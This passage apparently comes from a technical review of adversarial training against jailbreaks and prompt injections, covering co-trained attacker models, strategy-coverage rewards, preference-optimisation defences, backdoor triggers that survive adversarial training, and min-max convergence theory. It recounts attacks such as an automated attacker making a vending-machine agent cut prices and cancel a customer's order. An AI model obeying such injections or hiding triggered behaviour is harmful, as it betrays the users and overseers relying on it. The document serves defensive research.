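On WildJailbreak, attacks succeeded 37.2% of the time against the co-trained defender, compared with 50.5% against the defender trained on fixed attacks and 74.2% against the original model. On WildGuardTest, the rates were 8.0% with co-training and 12.2% with fixed attacks. The two defenders were almost equal on DAN, at 10.6% and 10.4% respectively. The defender trained on fixed attacks had quickly learned to respond harmlessly to nearly all of them, so its training score overstated its robustness against other attacks.

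The comparison used stored test prompts. The published results for PAIR, AutoDAN and X-Teaming compare Self-RedTeam only with the original models, so they do not show whether a learning attacker caused the improvement. Co-training took about 44% to 48% longer when neither defender received the extra training on ordinary answers.

Wen and colleagues made a closer comparison by freezing their attacker after its initial training and updating only the defender. The frozen attacker could still write new prompts, but it could not learn from the defender's responses. They also tried training without an attacker and training with an attacker that had not learned from the examples of rewriting strategies.

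| Training of the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model | Successful WildJailbreak attacks | Answers to harmless requests resembling jailbreaks | Answers to harmless XSTest requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 70.1% | 99.2% | 94.0% |
| Plain harmful requests, no attacker | 12.7% | 49.6% | 99.6% |
| Frozen attacker | 12.7% | 91.6% | 81.2% |
| Attacker without initial attack training | 8.0% | 87.6% | 88.8% |
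| Full MAGIC | 19.8% | 96.8% | 94.5% |

The full method allowed more successful attacks than any of the simpler versions, but it refused fewer harmless requests than the two simpler versions with an attacker. A defender can lower attack success by refusing more often, so these figures do not establish which kind of training made the model better at recognising attacks. That would require comparing defenders that refuse harmless requests equally often.

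The same problem affects the evidence that stronger attackers produce stronger defenders. When Bullwinkel and colleagues replaced a 7-billion-parameter attacker with a 14-billion-parameter one, attack success on WildJailbreak fell from 31.7% to 21.2%. But the share of harmless, jailbreak-like requests that the defender answered also fell, from 95.6% to 88.8%.

They also tried skipping the attacker's earlier attack training. Average attack success on WildJailbreak over three training runs was 32.1% without that training, compared with 21.8% with it, and the defender answered harmless XSTest requests about as often. This supports training the attacker first, but the standard deviation without that training was 16.9 points, so three runs are too few to measure the difference precisely. None of their three ablations froze the attacker throughout the defender's training.

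### GPT-Red and its population of defenders

OpenAI's experiments with GPT-Red provide more evidence about what a learning attacker adds. Wallace and colleagues first ran smaller experiments on direct prompt injections, in which a user tries to override the developer's instructions. The attacker was an internal model without the usual refusal training, and the defender was a small GPT-5 series model.

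The attacker's success rate rose and fell repeatedly during training. It fell each time the defender learned to resist a strategy, and the attacker then switched to new ones. Simple attacks appeared early and more elaborate ones later.

The success rate can change without either side improving. If GPT-Red's training had cycled, like the robot and the wind, later attackers would have lost the ability to beat earlier defenders. Wallace and colleagues tested this by pairing attackers and defenders saved at different stages. Later attackers almost always did better against every saved defender, including the early ones, so the attacker had kept its old skills while gaining new ones. The defender's robustness to attacks held out from training also rose fairly steadily.

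They then compared three sources of attacks for training the defender: a frozen model instructed to attack, a frozen model that could also test its attacks on the defender and revise them, and an attacker that learned during training. Defenders trained against the learning attacker improved fastest and ended up the most robust.

This is some of the best evidence for co-training, because the test attacks were held out and the comparison included an attacker that could revise its prompts. But the frozen attackers had only been given instructions, not trained to attack, so the advantage could have come from using a trained attacker rather than from continuing to train it. When Wen and colleagues tested a frozen attacker that had some attack training, the case for continuing to train the attacker was weaker.

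Attackers seem to benefit from training against a defender that also learns. An attacker that Wallace and colleagues trained against a frozen defender became better at beating that defender, but worse against others and more likely to repeat the same strategies. In *Chasing Moving Targets*, an attacker facing a fixed defender used one tactic in 86.3% of its attacks, while no tactic accounted for more than 30% of attacks by Self-RedTeam's co-trained attacker. Wen and colleagues caution that varied attacks are not necessarily effective.

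Even when the defender was learning too, the attacker often settled on a narrow class of attacks in early runs with a single defender. Once an attacker finds an attack that works, it gets more reward by repeating it than by trying alternatives that will mostly fail. Wallace and colleagues therefore trained the attacker against several defenders that were robust to different attacks. No single attack worked well on all of them, so the attacker had to look for each defender's weaknesses. In one run with nine frozen defenders, attacks that succeeded against one often failed against others, which suggests that the attacker had adapted to each.

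The final GPT-Red started from GPT-5.5, and its training used about as much computation as OpenAI's reinforcement learning for recent GPT-5 models. The defenders included OpenAI's most robust earlier models. To test GPT-Red on unfamiliar scenarios, Wallace and colleagues recreated the scenarios from a public competition in late 2025, in which people tried to plant instructions in material that AI agents read. They report that GPT-Red found a successful attack against GPT-5.1 in 84% of the scenarios, compared with 13% for the human competitors.

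GPT-Red also attacked an AI agent that ran a vending machine in OpenAI's office. After practising on a simulation, it made the real agent cut the price of an expensive item to $0.50, order a new item worth over $100 and offer it for $0.50, and cancel another customer's order. Wallace and colleagues note that people may still think of kinds of attack that GPT-Red would not.

### What GPT-5.6 learned from GPT-Red

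After OpenAI finished training GPT-Red, it used the model to generate prompt injections and included them in GPT-5.6's reinforcement learning. GPT-5.6 therefore did not take part in this co-training. Its results show what a model can learn from the attacks of a previously co-trained attacker, but not that attacker and defender must keep learning together.

Earlier versions of the attacker had already helped train several models, starting with GPT-5.2 according to OpenAI's paper, or GPT-5.3 according to its announcement. Across releases, this resembles alternating training with very long rounds. It also makes the final GPT-Red's contribution hard to isolate, because GPT-5.6 differs from its predecessors in many other ways.

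Wallace and colleagues kept some attacks and tasks out of GPT-5.6's training. They ranked a set of GPT-Red's attacks by how often each had worked against another model, trained GPT-5.6 on the weaker half and tested it on the stronger half. They also held out one dataset from each general area, such as web search, and all of agentic coding, in which a model works on software with files and other tools. The table gives the results of these and the other main tests.

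| Test | Source of the attacks | Result for GPT-5.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out attacks, datasets and domains | Stored attacks that had worked before, including GPT-Red's strongest | Just over 50% to 89% robustness |
| New exercise with the 2025 competition's scenarios | GPT-Red, testing and revising attacks against GPT-5.6 | Under 4% attack success |
| Rerun of the 2025 competition's human attacks | People, before GPT-5.6 existed | No successful attacks |
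| Direct prompt injections | GPT-Red | 0.05% attack success |

The first result looks much worse than the others because Wallace and colleagues chose attacks that had already succeeded. It is still encouraging, since GPT-5.6 had trained on weaker attacks and had never seen some of the tasks. Ambiguous cases and grading errors also kept every model below 100% in some tests.

In the new exercise, GPT-Red could adapt its attacks to GPT-5.6, so it was a stronger test than replaying old prompts. GPT-Red's success rate had fallen with each model from GPT-5.3 onwards. According to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*, OpenAI's August update said indirect attacks succeeded on average 3.77% of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol and 2.94% against GPT-5.6 Luna. Sol's rate for indirect attacks is about 75 times its rate for direct attacks.

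These figures are averages over attempts. If every attempt had an independent 3.77% chance of success, an attacker with ten attempts would succeed at least once about 32% of the time, but some scenarios may be much easier to attack than others. OpenAI ran the exercise without the additional safeguards around its deployed models, so the figures don't measure how often attacks on real users succeed.

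The exercise reused GPT-Red, the attacker that had supplied GPT-5.6's training attacks. GPT-Red could revise its text, but none of these tests trained it further against the finished GPT-5.6. The low success rates therefore show robustness to GPT-Red as it was when its training ended. A retrained version might do better, as retrained attackers did in Go.

The human attacks came from a different source, but people had written them for other models and could not change them when GPT-5.6 resisted. The grader recorded one successful attack, but people who inspected it found that the grader was wrong. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), a safety report on the August versions, reports a similar result for known attacks on connected services such as email. GPT-5.6 Sol resisted all of them, but so had GPT-5.5 Instant, so that test cannot distinguish the two models.

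For direct injections, Wallace and colleagues compared GPT-5.6 with GPT-5.1, which had been trained to follow the developer's instructions over the user's, but not on attacks from a strong automated attacker. On one class of attack discovered by an early version of GPT-Red, robustness rose from 5.2% for GPT-5.1 to 95.9% for GPT-5.6. GPT-5.6 also did better than GPT-5.1 on Tensor Trust, an external collection of attacks written by humans.

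These improvements do not seem to come from refusing more requests. The defender's reward in training depended on completing the user's task, and Wallace and colleagues report that GPT-5.6's general abilities did not decline. They also tested whether it had begun to refuse legitimate requests and concluded that it had not.

Robustness to prompt injections did not bring a clear improvement against jailbreaks. In OpenAI's August tests, attackers could adapt and escalate over a conversation, and GPT-5.6 Sol resisted them about as well as recent earlier models. GPT-Red had trained less on jailbreaks and conversations than on prompt injections, so training against its attacks may have done little to prepare GPT-5.6 for either. OpenAI calls the jailbreak results provisional, and it tested these versions at their lowest reasoning setting.

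OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, as "significantly more robust to prompt injections than GPT-5.6 Sol" but gives no success rates. It also reports better resistance to jailbreaks, including in longer interactions, and credits new training techniques without naming them. The improvement could come from stronger automated attackers, other changes in training, or both.

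## Why can training on many attacks leave a language model with narrow defences?

Collecting more successful attacks does not always make adversarial training work better. *PIPETTE* compared RL-Hammer and PISmith, two published tools that use reinforcement learning to train an attacker. The researchers ran both tools against the undefended language model Qwen3-4B on 560 pairs of a user's task and an attacker's goal. PISmith found 7,132 working prompt injections and RL-Hammer found 4,282. The researchers then used reinforcement learning to train one copy of the model on each collection.

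They tested both copies on 40 new pairs with three attacks not used in training. One attack used stored text, and the other two searched for a working injection with up to about 250 attempts per pair. The highest success rate among the three attacks was 47.5% against the copy trained on the larger collection and 27.5% against the other copy.

These rates are 19 and 11 of the 40 pairs. Treating the two results as independent samples gives a rough 95% interval of −1 to 41 points for the 20-point difference. Both copies faced the same pairs, so a paired analysis could be more precise. The researchers selected pairs on which simpler attacks had already beaten the undefended Qwen model, so the rates do not apply to tasks in general.

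They repeated the comparison with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. They also tried supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to repeat the actions it took when no injection was present. The larger collection gave the worse result in three of the four setups, but the difference was at most two pairs in every setup except the first.

PISmith had succeeded on 385 of the 560 training pairs and RL-Hammer on only 187, so PISmith's larger collection also covered more tasks. A shortage of training tasks therefore does not explain the result.

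### Many attacks, few strategies

*PIPETTE* attributes the result partly to attacks that repeat the same strategies. A strategy is the way an injection redirects the agent, regardless of wording. Both tools encourage variety but measure it by wording, so the attacker can satisfy them by rephrasing one strategy that works. The defender then trains on thousands of texts that use only a few strategies.

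To test this account, the researchers had a language model describe how each successful attack worked. An algorithm then summarised the descriptions as 32 recurring strategies. A second language model rated how fully the closest of these strategies explained a new attack, and the researchers rescaled the ratings to run from 0 to 1. They scored one of the three test attacks this way, using everything each tool had found up to a given point.

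RL-Hammer's score levelled off at about 0.20 on Qwen and 0.35 on Llama. PISmith's score stayed flat or fell gradually after the first 50 training steps. A growing collection cannot lose strategies, so a falling score must partly reflect the summary, where repeated attacks can displace rarer ones. The researchers also had not checked the second model's ratings against human judgements.

Their remedy gives the attacker an additional reward for new strategies:

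$$r_{\text{coverage}}=\text{success}\times(1-E)$$

Success is 1 or 0, and E measures how well the strategies found so far explain the attack. A successful attack with an E of 0.25 earns an extra 0.75, while one that known strategies explain completely earns nothing extra. The method updates the strategies every 25 steps and keeps the earlier descriptions, so the attacker cannot earn this reward by returning to an old strategy.

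The table gives the highest success rate of the three test attacks after training on each collection.

| Defender and training method | RL-Hammer's attacks | PISmith's attacks | PIPETTE's attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, reinforcement learning | 27.5% | 47.5% | 20.0% |
| Qwen, supervised fine-tuning | 15.0% | 12.5% | 2.5% |
| Llama, reinforcement learning | 25.0% | 27.5% | 10.0% |
| Llama, supervised fine-tuning | 15.0% | 20.0% | 5.0% |

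PIPETTE's attacks produced the most robust defender in every setup, and that defender's score on the unseen attack rose to about 0.60 on Qwen and 0.77 on Llama. This supports the repeated-strategy account but does not isolate variety as the cause, because PIPETTE's attacker also found the most attacks (8,299 on Qwen) and trained on three times as many pairs per step as the other two attackers.

### Measuring strategy collapse and forgetting

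PIPETTE trained each attacker against a fixed model. When attacker and defender learn together, a narrow attacker can also cause the defender to lose its resistance to attacks that have stopped appearing. *DACE* (Yu, Wen and colleagues, 2026) proposed separate measures for the attacker's narrowness and the defender's loss of resistance.

For strategy collapse, they sort attacks into a grid of 12 kinds of harm and 10 writing styles, which gives 120 cells. If p_b is the share of attacks in cell b, the measure is the entropy of these shares divided by its largest possible value:

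$$\frac{H(p)}{\log 120},\qquad H(p)=-\sum_b p_b\log p_b$$

The result is 1 when the attacks are spread evenly over the grid and 0 when they all fall in one cell. An even spread over only 12 of the cells gives about 0.52. The attacker counts as collapsed if the result is below a chosen threshold.

For adversarial forgetting, they keep the attacks that succeeded at training step t₀ and replay them at a later step t. If s_t(x) is the chance that attack x succeeds at step t, the measure is the average change:

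$$F(t_0,t)=\mathbb{E}_{x}\,[\,s_t(x)-s_{t_0}(x)\,]$$

A positive value means the defender has become more vulnerable to its old attacks, but F can be negative even when the defender has forgotten much of what it learned. Suppose a set of attacks succeeds 80% of the time when first collected, 5% after some training and 40% at the end. F is then −0.40, because it compares the final rate with the original 80%. Comparing the final rate with the lowest rate reached in between would reveal the forgetting.

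### Rewarding coverage and replaying old attacks

DACE builds on Wen and colleagues' MAGIC, but its attacker also earns a coverage reward when a new attack spreads the archive of successful attacks more evenly over the grid. The reward is the increase in the archive's entropy divided by the largest increase any single attack could have caused, or zero if entropy falls.

If three cells hold 8, 2 and 0 archived attacks, a new attack receives the full reward of 1 in the empty cell, about 0.33 in the second cell and nothing in the first. Without the division, the reward would shrink towards zero as the archive grew. Failed attacks still receive half of their coverage reward, so the attacker has some reason to explore cells where it has not yet succeeded.

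On the defender's side, each training batch combines 64 new attacks with 32 from the archive. DACE records how often each archived attack has recently succeeded and failed. If these counts are s and f, it estimates the attack's chance of success as

$$\hat p=\frac{1+s}{2+s+f}$$

DACE adds an attack to its archive after one success, with an estimated success rate of 2/3. One failure lowers this to 1/2, still above the 0.45 threshold for removal. DACE multiplies all success and failure counts by 0.9 every round, so old results lose influence as the defender changes. To choose an attack for replay, it draws a random value from each attack's range of plausible success rates and picks the attack with the highest value. This favours attacks that still work but also retests those with few trials.

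Two ablations suggest that the attacker's collapse and the defender's forgetting are separate problems. Without the coverage reward, the attacker reached only 34.7% of the grid, but the defender resisted replayed attacks about as well as with the full method. Without replay, the attacker reached 99.1% of the grid, but early attacks succeeded 3.4 times as often as with the full method. Varied attacks alone therefore did not prevent forgetting. Replay serves the same purpose as batch mixing in the image curricula.

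By Yu and colleagues' own definition of collapse, however, DACE's attacker was hardly more varied than MAGIC's. In the last 15 training steps, it used 88% of the grid's cells, compared with 46% for MAGIC's, but it used most of them rarely. Its entropy was therefore only slightly higher, at 3.457 compared with 3.382, which corresponds to about 32 equally used cells instead of 29. The attacks were also labelled differently, since DACE's attacker states its own strategy while Yu and colleagues labelled MAGIC's attacks afterwards.

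The two attackers differed more clearly when Yu and colleagues tested them on four language models not used in either training run. MAGIC's average success rate fell from 43.9% after 150 steps to 14.3% after 300, below the 33.5% of an untrained attacker, while DACE's rose from 63.5% to 67.7%. MAGIC's attacker had apparently specialised so much that it lost general skill. Wallace and colleagues had trained GPT-Red against several defenders to prevent a similar narrowing.

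Unfamiliar attacks also succeeded less often against DACE's defenders than against MAGIC's in the tests Wen and colleagues had used for MAGIC. The average success rate was lower by 4.3 percentage points on a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, 6.9 on a 14-billion-parameter one and 11.3 on Llama. On the smaller Qwen model, PAIR's success rate fell from 25.3% with MAGIC to 17.8% with DACE, but TAP's fell only from 35.6% to 33.4%, a difference of about seven of 320 requests. Each result comes from a single training run.

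Some of this improvement could come from extra training, since replay gives DACE's defender 50% more prompts per step. Different data for the attacker's initial training is a less likely cause, because when Yu and colleagues retrained MAGIC with their own data, its scores on standard safety tests stayed within 0.75 points of the published ones.

Attacks spread over several messages remain a serious weakness. X-Teaming still succeeded on 79.1% of requests against the smaller Qwen model, compared with 85.4% for MAGIC. The grid describes single messages, so covering all of it would still leave out these attacks.

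### Gaps in the training prompts

A strong and varied attacker can still miss large parts of ordinary language if it always starts from the same few prompts. Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues (2026) argue in *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs* that most research has focused on finding the worst perturbation near each training prompt. Training then protects the model against prompts close to the training prompts, but a natural rewording, such as the same request in the past tense or in another language, may be too different from any of them to be covered.

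Even if an attacker solves the inner maximisation of the min-max objective well, the average loss over training prompts can still be a poor estimate of the average over real prompts. Schmidt and colleagues found that robust learning can need many more examples than standard learning, which makes this problem worse.

Hu and colleagues used a diffusion language model, which learns prompts and responses together, to generate many plausible prompts for each harmful response. They call the resulting method distributional adversarial training (DAT). If the loss always lies between −M and M, they proved that

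$$|R_{\text{real}}-R_{\text{generated}}|\le 2M\varepsilon$$

The two risks are the average worst-case losses on real and generated prompts. The distance ε between the two prompt distributions is 0 if they are identical and 1 if they do not overlap. If M = 1 and ε = 0.1, the risks differ by at most 0.2.

The bound formalises the argument but does not guarantee that a trained model is safe. Nobody can measure ε for all natural language. The theorem also concerns the whole distribution of generated prompts, but in the experiments Hu and colleagues generated 1,000 prompts for each of 100 harmful behaviours and kept only the 16 most effective, which changes the distribution.

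During training, they also perturbed the numerical representation of each prompt, as in an earlier method called continuous adversarial training. The table gives attack success rates for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on 100 harmful behaviours. The last column gives the share of behaviours on which at least one attack in the full test succeeded. MixAT is an earlier method that trains on both numerical and textual attacks.

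| Training | GCG | PAIR | Best-of-N | Inpainting | Any attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adversarial training | 39% | 30% | 99% | 98% | 100% |
| Continuous adversarial training | 4% | 13% | 0% | 88% | 88% |
| MixAT | 4% | 3% | 2% | 77% | 77% |
| Generated prompts, no perturbation | 20% | 13% | 88% | 23% | 88% |
| DAT | 8% | 8% | 0% | 32% | 36% |

Training on generated prompts and training on perturbations protected the model against different attacks, and it needed both. On a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, at least one attack succeeded 18% of the time after training with DAT and 75% of the time after training with MixAT.

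DAT's large lead in the last column comes from the inpainting attack, which uses the same kind of diffusion sampling as DAT's training prompts. On the other attacks in the table, DAT did about as well as MixAT or slightly worse. The inpainting result therefore shows generalisation to new prompts from a source similar to the one used in training. The tests did not include the past-tense and translated prompts that motivated the method, so they do not show whether DAT defends against them.

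Two further experiments support the argument about coverage. When Hu and colleagues raised the number of generated prompts per behaviour from 1 to 16, inpainting's success rate fell from 54% to 22%. When they instead used 16 prompts that had rarely worked against the original model, the success rate was 61%. As with PISmith's attacks, the benefit of more examples depended on which examples were used.

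### Objectives that hold the defender back

The same attacks can also produce very different defenders, depending on the training method. In *PIPETTE*, training Qwen on PISmith's collection left a worst-case attack success rate of 47.5% with reinforcement learning and 12.5% with supervised fine-tuning. This difference is larger than any difference between the collections. But supervised fine-tuning lowered the share of ordinary tasks that Qwen completed from 61.9% to 53.6%, while reinforcement learning lowered it only to 60.8%. Some of the apparent robustness could come from agents that stop early and complete neither the user's task nor the attacker's.

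Reinforcement learning gave one reward for a whole task, so the reward could not distinguish obeying an injection from giving up. The full PIPETTE method also rewards individual tokens, by comparing how likely each token would be if the model had been told to ignore the injection with how likely it would be if the model had been told to obey. Qwen completed 65.0% of ordinary tasks when trained with this added reward and trained to check for injected instructions before acting.

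Chen and colleagues identified another problem in the training of Meta-SecAlign, the defence that adaptive attacks had broken more than 95% of the time. Meta-SecAlign uses DPO, with the original, undefended model as the frozen reference. Let y⁺ be the response to the user's task, y⁻ the response to the injection, π the model in training and π₀ the original. The loss is −log σ(m), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) and

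$$m=\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi(y^{+}\mid x_{\text{injected}})}{\pi(y^{-}\mid x_{\text{injected}})}-\log\frac{\pi_0(y^{+}\mid x_{\text{ref}})}{\pi_0(y^{-}\mid x_{\text{ref}})}\right]$$

In DPO, the reference input x_ref is the injected text, on which the original model tends to obey the attacker. Keeping the trained model close to the original therefore preserves some of that vulnerability. Chen and colleagues' Secure Preference Optimisation (SecPO) instead sets x_ref to the same input without the injection. The ideal defender would respond to injected text exactly as the original model responds to clean text, and developers can compute that target because they added the injections themselves.

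Suppose, for example, that the original model's log ratio of good to bad responses is −20 on the injected input and 40 on the clean one, and that training has raised it to 20 on the injected input. With β = 0.1, as in Chen and colleagues' experiments, m is 4 for DPO and −2 for SecPO. The size of the next update is proportional to σ(−m), which is about 0.02 for DPO and 0.88 for SecPO. DPO has almost stopped training on this example because the model has moved far from its starting point, while SecPO continues because the model is still far from the original model's behaviour on the clean input.

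Chen and colleagues also replaced Meta-SecAlign's fixed training attacks with the strongest injection found in 240 attempts against the current Llama model. They reused these injections to train the larger Qwen3.6-27B. The ablation changed the attacks and then the objective.

| Defender | Test attack | Fixed attacks, DPO | Stronger attacks, DPO | Stronger attacks, SecPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, 8 billion parameters | Genetic search | 89.1% | 29.2% | 12.3% |
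| Llama, 8 billion parameters | TAP | 84.6% | 31.9% | 12.2% |
| Llama, 8 billion parameters | PISmith | 95.1% | 23.5% | 7.0% |
| Qwen, 27 billion parameters | Genetic search | 93.7% | 60.9% | 13.3% |
| Qwen, 27 billion parameters | TAP | 90.1% | 46.5% | 12.5% |
| Qwen, 27 billion parameters | PISmith | 94.0% | 6.5% | 1.8% |

Changing the training attacks and changing the objective each helped against every test attack, so weak training attacks and the objective were separate causes of Meta-SecAlign's weakness. On Qwen, changing the objective lowered genetic search's success rate more than changing the attacks did. Training used none of the three test methods. The two searches had 800 attempts per example, and Chen and colleagues trained a new PISmith attacker against each finished defender. PISmith's low success rates may partly reflect its tendency to repeat strategies, so the searches are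 a useful second test.

The strongest test on agent tasks was a genetic search with a more capable attacker and up to 800 attempts per task. On 80 AgentDojo cases, it succeeded 78.8% of the time against Meta-SecAlign and 8.8% against the SecPO model. The SecPO model completed about as many ordinary tasks as the original model. On 1,838 cases from another benchmark, DTaP-Bench, stored attacks succeeded 45.9% of the time against Meta-SecAlign and 7.6% against the SecPO model.

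The SecPO model was trained only on simple instruction-following examples, not on agent tasks. Although it was trained only on text, it also resisted instructions hidden in images, and no attack succeeded in any of three tests. Narrow training tasks therefore did not prevent broad robustness when the attacks and the objective were good.

These results apply when the agent knows which parts of its input are untrusted. Chen and colleagues tested the SecPO model with reasoning turned off. In 75 of its 140 failures on DTaP-Bench, the model carried out the attacker's instruction and also completed the user's task. A user who checked only whether the task was finished would have missed these attacks.

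### Triggers that the attacker never finds

A model may also contain a weakness that the training attacks never reach. Hubinger, Denison and colleagues (2024) planted such weaknesses in *Sleeper Agents*. They trained a language model to respond with hostility when its prompt contained a particular trigger and to behave normally otherwise. They then searched for other prompts that produced the hostile response and trained the model not to give it.

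After this adversarial training, the model almost never gave the hostile response to the prompts from the search, but still gave it nearly every time the trigger was present. Hubinger and colleagues concluded that the training had taught the model to recognise its trigger more precisely. A developer who did not know the trigger would have seen a model that resisted almost every attack found. The experiment shows that adversarial training may fail to remove a hidden trigger, not that ordinary training creates one.

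Later studies found that some triggers are easier to remove. In *Future Events as Backdoor Triggers* (2024), Price, Panickssery and colleagues trained models to misbehave when they saw news from after their training data ended. Ordinary safety training removed this behaviour more effectively than behaviour triggered by a simple phrase, but the difference was smaller in the larger model they tested.

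In *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2024) trained a model while perturbing its internal activations instead of its prompts. This helped to remove planted triggers unknown to the developers, because a perturbation can produce the harmful behaviour without the trigger text. But the method does not protect against every attack that uses ordinary prompts. When Hu and colleagues tested a Llama model trained this way, at least one of their jailbreak attacks succeeded on 94% of harmful behaviours.

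## How can one tell whether min-max training as a whole has converged?

In ordinary training, gradient descent with small enough steps does not raise the loss, and under mild conditions it approaches a point where the gradient is zero. *Non-convex Min-Max Optimization* (Razaviyayn, Huang and colleagues, 2020) explains that min-max training has neither property in general. The defender's updates lower the loss and the attacker's updates raise it, so a flat loss curve may mean that neither side can improve, or that their improvements cancel out. It may also mean that the attack has stopped working, as in the TRADES runs with gradient masking. Li and colleagues linked such runs to larger learning rates, more classes and a smaller weight on the robustness part of the loss. FOSC cannot show whether training as a whole has converged, because it measures only the attack on the current defender.

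### Loss, equilibrium and the duality gap

Let x be the defender's parameters, y the attacker's choice and f(x, y) the loss, which x minimises and y maximises. At a Nash equilibrium (x*, y*), neither player can gain by changing its own choice while the other stays put:

$$f(x^*,y)\;\le\; f(x^*,y^*)\;\le\; f(x,y^*)\qquad\text{for all } x, y$$

Suppose a defender picks x to minimise the loss f(x, y) = xy and an attacker picks y to maximise it, with both numbers between −1 and 1. The only equilibrium is (0, 0), where the loss is 0. The loss is also 0 at (0.5, 0), but there the attacker could raise it to 0.5 by moving to y = 1. A developer who watched only the loss could mistake this point for the equilibrium.

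The duality gap adds up what both players could still gain:

$$\max_{y'} f(x,y')-\min_{x'} f(x',y)\;=\;|x|+|y|$$

The expression on the left applies to any game of this kind, and the one on the right is its value in this game. The gap is zero at an equilibrium and positive everywhere else. At (0.5, 0) the gap is 0.5, all of it the attacker's potential gain.

Suppose both players now take simultaneous gradient steps of size 0.1 from (0.5, 0). Each step replaces x with x − 0.1y and y with y + 0.1x, which multiplies the squared distance from the equilibrium by 1.01. The players spiral outwards, and after 100 steps they are about 0.82 from the equilibrium, at roughly (−0.70, −0.42). The loss passes through zero four times in each revolution. If the players updated alternately instead, they would circle the equilibrium at a roughly constant distance without converging.

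The average of the first 100 points is about (−0.04, 0.12), only 0.13 from the equilibrium. Each step changes x by −0.1y, so the average y is the net decrease in x divided by 0.1 × 100, or (0.50 + 0.70)/10 = 0.12. As long as the points stay inside the square, the net change in x is at most 2, so the average y approaches zero as the number of steps grows.

Averaging works here because the loss is linear in each player's choice, so the loss at an average choice equals the average of the losses. A neural network's loss is not linear in its weights. For example, a network that multiplies its input by a weight a and then by a weight b returns the input unchanged when the weights are (1, 1) or (−1, −1), but always returns zero when they are averaged to (0, 0). Running averages of weights did help several of the image classifiers described earlier, but these averages combined successive versions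 of one network, and the equilibrium argument does not explain why they helped.

A developer can keep the argument valid by averaging behaviour instead of weights. The developer saves many checkpoints and chooses one at random for each input, so the expected loss is by definition the average of their losses. The attacker must not know which checkpoint the system has chosen.

### Why the order of moves matters

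The definition of a Nash equilibrium treats the players as if they chose at the same moment. In adversarial training, the defender's parameters come first and the attacker responds to them. Jin, Netrapalli and Jordan (2019), in *What is Local Optimality in Nonconvex-Nonconcave Minimax Optimization?*, therefore argue that Nash equilibrium is the wrong target for such problems. What matters for the defender is its worst-case loss:

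$$\varphi(x)=\max_{y} f(x,y)$$

A global minimax point consists of an x that minimises φ and a y that is the worst attack on that x. If f is convex in x and concave in y, the order of minimising and maximising does not affect the value of the game. Neural networks do not satisfy these conditions.

Jin and colleagues illustrate the difference between a Nash equilibrium and a minimax solution with the loss f(x, y) = sin(x + y). Whatever x the defender picks, the attacker can choose a y that makes the loss 1. If the defender moved second, it could always make the loss −1. No pair of fixed choices is a Nash equilibrium, because at least one player can always do better by changing its choice. Every x is still a minimax solution, since each has the same worst-case loss of 1.

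A second function, f(x, y) = −x² + 5xy − y², has a minimax point at (0, 0) that is not an equilibrium. *Optimality conditions for nonsmooth nonconvex-nonconcave min-max problems and generative adversarial networks* (Jiang and Chen, 2022) analyses it for x and y between −1 and 1. If the attacker stays at y = 0, the defender can lower the loss from 0 to −0.04 by moving to x = 0.2, but the attacker can then raise it to 0.21 by moving to y = 0.5. The defender does best to stay at x = 0. The duality gap at (0, 0) is still 1, because a defender facing an attacker fixed at y = 0 could reach a loss of −1 by moving to x = 1. A positive gap therefore does not prove that a defender could be more robust.

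Since global solutions are hard to find, researchers also use local conditions. The simplest is stationarity, which Razaviyayn and colleagues point out has two meanings in min-max problems. A point is game-stationary if neither player can improve to first order by a small move of its own. This is easy to check but ignores the order of moves. A point is optimisation-stationary if the worst-case loss φ is stationary there, which accounts for the order of moves but may be intractable to check.

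Jin and colleagues proposed the local minimax point as a stricter condition. The attack must be a local maximum, and no small move by the defender may lower the loss once the attacker has made a small reply. Formally, for every sufficiently small δ and all x and y within δ of x* and y*,

$$f(x^*,y)\;\le\; f(x^*,y^*)\;\le\;\max_{\|y'-y^*\|\le h(\delta)} f(x,y')$$

where h(δ) shrinks to zero as δ does. The attacker's reply may be larger than the defender's move, as long as both become arbitrarily small. The point (0, 0) in the second example meets this condition. Any local Nash equilibrium meets it too, but some problems have no local minimax point at all.

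The best defender may not be at a game-stationary point. Jin and colleagues give the example f(x, y) = 0.2xy − cos y, with x between −1 and 1 and y between −2π and 2π. The defender's best choice is x = 0, where the attacks y = π and y = −π both give a loss of 1. Moving x in either direction increases the loss from one of these attacks. Yet at (0, π), the gradient with respect to x is 0.2π, or about 0.63. Checking that gradient would wrongly suggest that the defender could still improve.

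### What Danskin's theorem permits

The same example reveals a problem with the usual justification for PGD training, in which the defender takes a gradient step while the attack stays fixed. Danskin's theorem describes how the worst-case loss changes as the defender moves in a direction h:

$$\varphi'(x;h)=\max_{y\in Y^*(x)}\;\langle \nabla_x f(x,y),\,h\rangle$$

Here Y*(x) is the set of all attacks that reach the maximum. If there is only one such attack, the gradient of the worst-case loss is the gradient at that attack, and a small step against it lowers the loss. Razaviyayn and colleagues state the theorem for a loss that is strongly concave in y, which guarantees a single maximum. If several attacks tie and the loss is convex in the defender's parameters, the possible slopes of φ are all the weighted averages of the gradients at those attacks, as *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs,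 They Are Features* (2019) sets out.

Mądry and colleagues drew a stronger conclusion, that a step against the gradient at any one maximiser lowers the worst-case loss unless that gradient is zero. They proved that the worst-case loss rises along the gradient and inferred that it falls in the opposite direction, but at a kink it can rise in both directions. In the example above, a step of size 0.1 against the gradient at (0, π) moves x from 0 to about −0.063. The loss under the old attack falls to 0.96, but the attacker can switch to y = −π and raise it to 1.04.

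Latorre, Krawczuk and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Actual Descent Directions for Adversarial Training*, gave a counterexample to the corollary and proposed a remedy, which *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness* (2024) also describes. Their method collects several strong attacks on the same input and finds the best weighted average of their gradients. In the example, the gradients at π and −π are 0.63 and −0.63. Weighting them equally gives zero, so the defender correctly stays where it is. But Latorre and colleagues report that ordinary PGD training still works better for networks with ReLU units and batch normalisation, both very common, and that current theory cannot explain why.

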